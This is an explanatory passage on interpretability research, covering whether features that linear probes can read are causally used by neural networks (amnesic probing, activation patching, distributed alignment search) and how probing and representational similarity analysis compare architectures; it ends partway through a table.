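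*Crypto-Nets* (2014) describes how neural networks can also run on encrypted data, using only addition and multiplication. In the toy scheme, each operation makes the remainder larger, and decryption fails once the remainder passes 101. Practical schemes have a similar limit on the number of operations, and *Crypto-Nets* credits Gentry (2009) with first showing how to remove it.

The example proves that a system can use a feature without encoding it in any readily detectable form, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that encrypted computation is too slow for many uses, which may hint at why brains and trained networks arrive at simpler formats. The output layer in their own network read the hard feature with a single weighted sum, so that feature was nothing like an encrypted one.

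### What analysing representations can still achieve

The features that stand out in Lampinen and colleagues' networks do affect the output, so finding them gives a true but partial account. The researchers worry that if strong signals are the easiest to find and also tend to be the simplest to interpret, a whole field could concentrate on them and overlook features that matter just as much. They don't conclude from this that people should stop analysing representations.

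They doubt that a better metric would solve this. Cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, gave similar biases. Ignoring variance would create a different problem. Most directions in a layer are irrelevant to the output, so a method that weighted them all equally would mostly describe noise. The basic network, for example, has only two outputs, so at most two of the 64 dimensions in its last hidden layer can affect them.

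Causal tests provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually use methods such as regression, clustering or principal components to choose what to test, so the tests can miss the same features as those methods. A strong edit to one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making the first look like the only one that matters.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the system does, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. In the basic network, this check would quickly show that something is missing, because the easy feature can't explain the second output. The check is much harder for a brain or a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours.

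## Does the network use what a probe can read?

Researchers can test causal use either by removing a feature from the activations or by replacing its value. Barez and colleagues point out that removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the information, while replacement tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Removing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the language model BERT to see which ones it uses to predict words. Their method has four steps:

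1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations. If the probe has a single list of weights $w$, the activations $h$ become

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. Fit a new probe to what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does practically no better than always guessing the most common value.
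4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and compare its outputs with the original ones.

The repetition is necessary because a network can encode the same property in several directions. But removing many directions could harm the network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. BERT's last layer has 768 activations, and before any removal it predicted words with 94% accuracy. (The words were visible in the input here, which makes the task easy.)

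| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
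| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true tags back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than they suggest, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost no information in the representation. BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions.

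Removal also affects some words more than others. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Amnesic probing by repeated projection can miss information that a linear probe cannot find, and it can remove other properties that correlate with the target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) adds that repeated projection makes random changes to the activations. Mean projection and LEACE remove the target information more selectively.

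### Swapping a feature's value

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the network on a source input and record the activations at some point in the network. They then run it on a base input, replace the activations at that point with the recorded ones, and let the network compute its output from there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Suppose we copy the activations of one part of the model from this run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

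One can also swap a single direction and leave everything else alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the edited activations are

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

In the toy network with the representation $(3a,\ 0.3b)$, swapping the second activation between two inputs flips the output whenever their values of $b$ differ, and swapping the first never flips it. Each feature in this network has its own activation, but in most networks one first has to find the direction that represents a feature.

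### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how swapping individual units can fail. Their example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that has to report whether both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It is always right.

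Suppose we think $h_1$ encodes $x_1$. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, so swapping $x_1$ should change the answer to yes. The base has hidden activations (−0.34, 0.94) and the source has (0.60, 1.28). Swapping $h_1$ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still no. The swap fails because each unit mixes both inputs. If we instead rotate the hidden activations by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is yes.

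Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by gradient descent. It starts from a hypothesis about which intermediate values the network computes. For every pair of inputs, the hypothesis predicts what the network should output after a swap. DAS keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts the rotation $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{loss}\big(\text{output after a swap along } R,\ \text{predicted output}\big)$$

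The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. In the original method, researchers have to choose the number of dimensions for each value by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual choice with a number learned during the search.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. With the best settings, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, while a search over groups of individual units reached only 60%. The rival hypothesis, that the layer just stores the first object, scored about 51%, close to chance.

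A hypothesis can score highly without describing the network correctly. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a perfect alignment for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second search separated the same activations into representations of the two words with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

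Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on networks with random weights. It failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose as the hidden layer became far larger than the 16-number input. DAS scores for very wide layers, like probe scores, therefore need to be compared with scores from an untrained network.

### Why an accurate probe can point in the wrong direction

DAS finds a direction by its effect on the output, while a probe is fitted only to predict the feature. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) examine when the two methods agree. They study regression probes, which predict a number, and vary the strength of the penalty on large weights (regularisation).

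To see what the penalty does, subtract the averages from the activations and the feature, and describe the activations by their coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated with each other, so we can find the probe's weight on each component separately. For one component, let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ and $f_j$ the feature's value. The probe's weight $w$ minimises

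$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), this is ordinary least squares, and with one it is called ridge regression. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

$$2\sum_j z_j (w z_j - f_j) + 2\lambda w = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $w$ on one side gives

$$w\,\Big(\lambda + \sum_j z_j^2\Big) = \sum_j f_j z_j$$

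Dividing both sides by $n$ turns the sums into averages, so

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the feature, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinate.

A direction unrelated to the feature has a true covariance of zero with it, but in a sample of $n$ examples the covariance will typically be about $\sigma \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the direction's standard deviation and $\sigma_f$ is the feature's. With 10,000 examples, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the sample covariance is typically 0.01 × 1/100 = 0.0001. The direction's variance is also 0.0001, so its unpenalised weight is about 1. A direction that the network uses, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5.

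| Direction | Covariance | Variance | Weight with $\lambda = 0$ | Weight with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

The unused direction barely affects the probe's predictions, because a weight of 1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But it greatly changes the probe's direction. With 100 such directions, the used one would have $0.5^2/(0.5^2 + 100) \approx 0.25\%$ of the squared weight. A swap along the probe's direction would then move the used coordinate by roughly 0.25% of the difference between the two inputs, so the output would hardly change. With $\lambda = 100$, the swap would move it by about 96% of the difference.

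#### Results for two networks

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two transformers. The first, a small one, predicts the next symbol generated by a random process with three hidden states. The ideal way to predict it is to track the probability of each hidden state, so these probabilities are the feature. For any set of these probabilities, one can calculate what the network should output.

The second is Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations at the point probed. The feature is a person's year of birth. The experiment used 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". The activations' components along one direction were swapped between prompts for two people, to test whether the model's predicted decade changed to the other person's. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the network's output after an edit and the output it should give.

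| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda = 10{,}000$) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
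| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe predicted the feature best but steered the output worst. For Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved that loss, but its typical error was still $\sqrt{7.07} \approx 2.7$ decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. So the ridge direction steers the model only partially, as does DAS.

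Testing probes on new data doesn't reliably expose the problem. It did for Llama, where the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, however, the least-squares probe had almost no effect on the output, even though it was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

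Sampling noise can't explain the main result for the small transformer, because Emneby and colleagues fitted those probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. One direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. The formula explains why a small covariance in that direction leads to a huge weight, but the researchers don't explain where the covariance comes from.

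They also considered whether several ineffective directions might work in combination. When they restricted DAS in Llama to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, it still found no direction that affected the output. Those components account for about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the result doesn't completely rule out a combined effect.

The ridge probes have an advantage that the table doesn't show. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen of them with different penalties and chose the one with the lowest intervention loss. They recommend choosing the penalty this way, so getting the probe requires a causal test. Still, the fitting itself used only the feature's values, so it's informative that any of these probes came within 30 degrees of the DAS direction. The language-model evidence comes from one feature in one model, and the theory covers regression probes,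 whereas most probes are classifiers.

### Quiet features that a network does use

Ridge regression reduces the weight on low-variance directions whether or not the network uses them. This seems like a problem, because networks can rely on features that explain little variance. How much it matters depends on how quiet the feature is. The penalty multiplies a direction's weight by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

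With $\lambda/n = 0.01$ as above, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 0.1 keeps 91%, and one with variance 0.0001 keeps 1%. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature, the hard feature explained about a tenth as much variance as the easy one, so a penalty of this size would hardly affect a probe for the hard feature.

The penalty could turn the probe away from the direction the network uses if that direction has a much lower variance. Suppose the network uses a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.8 with the feature, and ignores one with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on them are 80 and 0.5, so it points almost exactly along the used direction. With $\lambda = 100$, the weights are 0.79 and 0.495, and the probe is 32 degrees from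 the used direction. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, it is 80 degrees away and mostly follows the ignored direction.

Choosing the penalty by its effect on the output is therefore safer than always using a strong one, since in this case a weak one would do better on the test. Emneby and colleagues don't claim that the directions a network uses must have high variance, and their Llama probe largely ignored the direction with the most variance, which had about 6,700 times as much as the probe's own direction. But the directions that worked in their two networks both had fairly high variance, so their procedure is still untested on low-variance features.

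### Counting objects

Activations can also affect the output even when a probe reads little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count up to ten simple shapes. The network keeps separate activations for each patch of the image. It also has a summary token that collects information from the patches, and it computes its answer from that token.

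They made pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one object removed, and swapped activations between the images in each pair at different layers. They also trained probes to read the number of objects from single patches and from the summary token.

| Activations | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Low but rising | Can change the answer |
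| Object patches, last layers | Over 90% | None |
| Summary token, middle layers | Over 90% | None |
| Summary token, last layers | Over 90% | Changes the answer |

The first row is the most surprising. Huang and Chang used one image with a single object and another with the same object plus a second one. When they copied the shared object's activations from the two-object image into the one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The object's patch looked the same in both images, so the copied activations must have carried information about the rest of the image.

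That information seems to be a rough signal rather than an exact count. In a test with three objects, copying one object's activations into a one-object image raised the answer to 2, but never to 3. A rough signal could change an answer without letting a probe tell ten counts apart. The probes also had only about 750 training images for 768 activations, so a lack of data may explain some of the low accuracy.

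The second row is partly due to the architecture, because the patches can't affect the answer once the summary token has stopped collecting information from them. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token has no effect in the middle layers because later layers are still adding information to it. If so, the later information may overwrite the swapped count, and the test doesn't show whether the original count would have mattered without that later information.

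### Taking apart a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a probe direction are responsible for its effect on behaviour. The probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), even when the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's "True" or "False" answer for 18.1% of statements.

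They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 learned directions. They ranked these directions first by alignment with the probe, then by gradient, meaning how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the direction's activity. The top 16 of each ranking shared only two directions, and the top 200 shared 22. The rank correlation was 0.10.

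They removed several sets of 16 directions and measured both how often the answer changed and how much the probe's reading moved:

| Directions removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
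| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Directions that were high in both rankings thus changed the answer about twice as often as those most aligned with the probe, while moving the probe's reading less. But the best set came from the probe and the activations alone, without any information about the model's behaviour. It took account of how active each direction is as well as its alignment. If $f_i$ is the activity of direction $d_i$, its contribution to the probe's reading is

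$$f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A direction with an alignment of 0.8 that is rarely active contributes less than one with an alignment of 0.3 that is strongly active on most inputs. Ranking directions by alignment alone ignores how active they are. The title is therefore broader than the main result, which is that the probe's weights alone are not enough to tell which directions matter.

Removing the shared directions also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The directions seem to push the model towards saying "True" regardless of whether the statement is true. All these results come from one layer of one model.

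### Steering what belongs to what

A direction can be easy to decode in every model but steer some models much better than others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied relations such as Paris being part of France. It estimated a linear map from the model's representation of the smaller concept to that of the larger one, then inverted the map to get a direction for each larger concept, such as "part of France".

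They measured decodability by whether the correct direction matched the activations best. To test causal use, they subtracted one direction and added another, for example replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the activations for Paris. The edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are the results for two of their four models:

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
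|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: decoded correctly | 76% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: edit succeeded | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B: decoded correctly | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B: edit succeeded | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

For organisms, the directions decode nearly as well in the Qwen model as in the Llama model, but edits along them succeed about a fifth as often. The edits may have missed the directions that the Qwen model uses, or left other copies of the answer in place. Their lower success rate doesn't show that the model lacks or ignores the information, since Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the models could answer correctly.

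In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits worked 56% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size worked 0.14% of the time, so the successful edits were not just the result of disturbing the model. When a map estimated on one kind of concept was applied to another, decoding often still worked fairly well, but editing mostly failed. So a direction that predicts the right answer across domains may not be the one the model uses in each of them.

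They also tested whether an edit changed the facts that follow from it. Changing the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed the model's answers from Western Asia to Northern Africa, and from Asia to Africa. Across many such edits to places in Llama 3.1 8B, each of which should have changed all three levels, the direct parent (the country, for Tiberias) changed 30% of the time, the next level 56% and the highest level 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the country, one would expect the country to change at least as often as the continent. The edit probably changes information about the larger region directly.

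### When a causal test misleads

#### Activations that never occur naturally

A causal test can show how a network responds to activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally.

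This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In another of their examples, a network classifies an input as A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero for all four. To turn a B into an A, one might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. The network now classifies it as A, but only because of the third unit, which plays no part in classifying real examples of A.

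Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, move activations away from their natural distribution in real models. They reduced this shift in DAS by penalizing edited activations that differ from natural ones with the intended feature values. A small penalty left the accuracy of swaps about the same. The penalty makes problems less likely, but an edit could still activate a silent part of the network.

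#### Directions that only seem to carry a feature

DAS may be especially vulnerable because it searches for any direction that produces the expected output. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

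Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what a successful swap should give, although the third unit hasn't changed. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transferred part of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

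The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and it uses the order of the names to choose the right name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes this order in one feed-forward layer and in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0%, the swap has no effect, and above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

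| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward layer, one direction had a larger effect than all the activations together, which is a warning sign. Removing the part of that direction that later layers can't read eliminated most of the effect. The same check made little difference in the residual stream, so the direction there is probably real. It would be sensible to run this simple check whenever DAS finds a direction inside a feed-forward layer.

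It also matters for using DAS as the standard for judging probes. Emneby and colleagues say they limited the risk by swapping in only naturally occurring values, but the swap in the copying network also uses only such values. A better reason to trust their result is that the ridge probes also changed the output. A normally silent direction hardly varies with the feature, so a probe should give it little weight.

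#### Mechanisms that mask one another

A causal test can also miss a feature that the network uses. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one cause at a time would show no effect from either rock, because the other would still break the bottle.

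Two sets of activations in a network could carry the same feature at the same time. Mueller says that nobody had yet demonstrated this in language models, but researchers have found backup mechanisms there that become active only when the main one fails. In amnesic probing, later layers of BERT sometimes recovered a property that Elazar and colleagues had removed from an earlier layer. If removing a feature has no effect, the network may still have used it but had another way to get it.

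Removing several components together can reveal such cases, but there are too many combinations to try all of them. Mueller suggests searching step by step, and adding a feature where it is absent. If either copy of a feature is enough to produce the behaviour, adding one copy should produce it.

#### Features nobody thought to test

These tests also cover only features that someone has already thought of. Amnesic probing needs labels for the property it removes, and DAS needs a hypothesis about what the network computes. As Mueller points out, a low DAS score doesn't show what is wrong with the hypothesis. Even when the score is high, there may be a better hypothesis that no one has tested. Geiger and colleagues discovered that BERT had stored two separate words only by running another search specifically for that.

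## How can one compare what different architectures learn?

The usual way to compare pretrained networks is to fit a linear probe to each one on the same labelled images and rank the networks by probe accuracy. But accuracy also depends on where the probe takes activations from, how it combines them and what kind of model the probe is, so changing the probe can change the ranking.

### Where the probe reads

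Each block of a transformer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which expands the activations for each image patch (or word) into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. Researchers normally probe the output of the last block. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues fitted over 144,000 probes at eight points within the blocks of 15 vision models and 9 language models.

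The table compares the 307-million-parameter versions of three of the vision models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and AIMv2 learned by predicting the next piece of its input. iWildCam consists of photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Probe accuracy (%) | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, output of last block | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| iWildCam, inside last feed-forward step | 72.2 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
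| iWildCam, best location for each model | 73.1 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of 18 datasets, output of last block | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| Average of 18 datasets, inside last feed-forward step | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Average of 18 datasets, best location for each model | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.2 |

On iWildCam, AIMv2 is first at the usual location, last inside the feed-forward step and first again when each model is probed at its best location. The averages keep the same order throughout, so they are a safer basis for a ranking than any single dataset. (The best locations were chosen by test accuracy, which makes those figures slightly too high.)

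Across 270 combinations of vision model and dataset, the best place to probe was just after the nonlinear function in a feed-forward step in 64.8% of cases, and at the output of any block in only 5.9%. Part of that advantage may come from the greater number of activations there, which gives the probe more weights. Kutluozen and colleagues' result on random networks also suggests that a wide layer makes many features readable even without training.

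Probing at the usual location also puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. Moving the probe to the best location removed 15.7% of the errors for older vision transformers trained with labels, but only 7.6% for DINOv3, which had far more pretraining. In the 307-million-parameter versions, this narrowed the average gap between the two from 13.8 points to 11.1. Among the language models, Qwen3 8B trails Llama3 3B by 1.3 points at the last block, ties with it at a normalisation layer 60% of the way through, and leads by 0.3 points when each is probed at its best location.

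A model's last layers can be worse to probe than its middle ones, and one reason seems to be that the test data differ from the pretraining data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found that the last layers of a vision transformer got worse, relative to the middle ones, as the test images became less like its pretraining images. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, the last layer was the best one to probe. A comparison of last layers therefore partly measures how similar the test images are to each model's pretraining images.

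### Which tokens, and what kind of probe

A probe on a vision transformer can read either the summary token or the average of the patches, and this choice can reverse which feature seems better encoded, even within a single network. Kutluozen and colleagues tried both when recovering the positions of objects from DINOv3. From the summary token, they recovered the positions of large objects slightly better than those of small animals ($R^2$ of 0.89 and 0.87). From the averaged patches, they recovered the positions of small animals much better than those of large objects (0.91 and 0.77).

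An attentive probe learns which patches to read. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes a simple version. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one column for each patch. The probe learns several lists of weights $u_j$, and each of them produces its own weighted average of the patches:

$$a_j = \text{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

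The attention weights $a_j$ sum to 1 across the patches, $W_j$ is a learned matrix, and a linear classifier takes all the $y_j$ together as input. The table shows how this affects ImageNet accuracy for three networks trained on ImageNet without labels. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, while DINO and BYOL learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.

| Accuracy (%) | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
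|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, no probe | 46.1 | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Linear probe | 67.7 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| Attentive probe | 75.6 | 77.8 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.6 | 82.8 | 77.7 |

MAE is last with a linear probe, second with an attentive one and first after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figures come from the networks' original papers, which used different training set-ups, so MAE's 0.8-point lead over DINO may not mean much. But DINO's lead over MAE falls from 30 points in the first row to about 2 in the third, and that drop is too large to dismiss. MAE's training never required it to collect information about the whole image in one place, so methods that read a single summary underrate it.

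In Xu and colleagues' terms, each probe measures the information usable by a different family of models, so neither gives the true ranking. A linear probe is better for testing what a simple classifier could do with the summary token, and an attentive probe is better for measuring what the patches together contain.

More flexible probes can score well on noise when data are scarce. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), a network trained with labels had the highest AUC with a linear probe (0.768), but MAE scored higher than that network with a probe built from decision trees (0.713). However, the same kind of tree-based probe scored 0.689 on random numbers unrelated to the images, while a linear probe scored 0.474 on them. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that MAE encodes the classes nonlinearly.

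### Content and style

Accuracy on object labels doesn't show what else a network encodes. University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* compares five ways of pretraining the same architecture by testing the networks on pictures of everyday objects repainted in many artistic styles. For each picture, the test finds the other picture with the most similar summary token. In the late layers, the two pictures had the same style less than 1% of the time for all five methods. Applying a linear probe for style raised this rate to about 88%. The networks therefore encoded style, but it had almost no effect on which pictures had the most similar summary tokens.

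The project also tested whether photographs turned into line drawings still matched others of the same category. They did 97.9% of the time for DINOv3 and 25.5% for MAE. That gap probably overstates the difference in what the two models encode, because this test also compares summaries directly, and MAE did worst with that method above.

Networks with different pretraining methods usually differ in their training data too. CLIP, for example, learned from up to 100 times as many images as DINO. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training both from scratch with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of epochs. Only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes on ImageNet then scored 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

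Despite these similar scores, CLIP was 20.6 points better at telling car models apart and 9.3 points better on bird species, while DINO was 2 points better on flowers. Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one network treated as similar and the other didn't. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or the text in them, while DINO tended to group them by colour and style.

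The numerical check supports the claim about CLIP better than the claim about DINO. Images of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more. For simple visual patterns, the averages were 0.497 and 0.478, which are too close to show that DINO is more sensitive to them. The best evidence comes from connecting each network to a language model and asking questions about images. The combined model answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO, and the two were about equal on most other questions. The difference in the representations therefore affects what another model can do with them.

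### Representational similarity analysis

Liu and colleagues compared networks by which images they treat as similar. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this systematically:

1. Give both systems the same inputs and record the activations.
2. For each system, compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, and put the distances in a matrix.
3. Correlate the entries above the diagonal of one matrix with those of the other.

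The method doesn't require any correspondence between individual units, so one can compare layers of different widths, or a network with a brain. The toy network described earlier, with the representation $(3a,\ 0.3b)$, makes a simple example. Let $a$ be colour (+1 for red, −1 for green) and $b$ shape (+1 for a triangle, −1 for a square). The distances between the four possible inputs are:

| | Red triangle | Red square | Green triangle | Green square |
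|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.03 |
| Red square | 0.6 | 0 | 6.03 | 6 |
| Green triangle | 6 | 6.03 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Green square | 6.03 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The entries above the diagonal, row by row, are 0.6, 6, 6.03, 6.03, 6 and 0.6. For a network that represents only colour, as a single activation $a$, they are 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. For one that represents only shape, they are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2. The toy network's correlation is 1.00 with the colour network and −0.50 with the shape network, but its output depends entirely on shape. Multiplying its second activation by 100 swaps the two correlations without changing the output.

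#### What counts as a high similarity

Hermann and Lampinen applied RSA to the networks they had trained to classify images by shape, texture or colour. The average similarity was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape and 0.619 between two untrained networks. It was only 0.408 between two networks trained on texture, although they had learned the same task.

These figures show why an RSA score needs a reference point. A similarity of 0.5 between two architectures would be high if both had learned texture and low if both had learned shape. The task affected similarity much more than the architecture or the layer. Networks trained on different tasks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other.

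#### Easy features dominate

Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks trained on binary strings with an easy and a hard feature. A network trained to output both features had a representation very similar to that of a network trained on just the easy one. RSA alone would suggest that the first network computes only the easy feature, even though it also outputs the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues later trained networks to compute different pairs of features and compared the networks with one another. Two networks that computed the same two hard features (each was whether a group of digits contained an odd number of 1s) looked less like each other than like a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave much the same pattern as Euclidean distance.

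The two ways of computing XOR described earlier show how this can happen. One network has units for "only $X$" and "only $Y$", and the other has units for "at least one" and "not both". A third network just copies the two digits. In all three, inputs that differ in one digit are at a distance of 1. The other two distances are:

| Network | Between 00 and 11 | Between 10 and 01 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR from "only $X$" and "only $Y$" | 0 | 1.41 |
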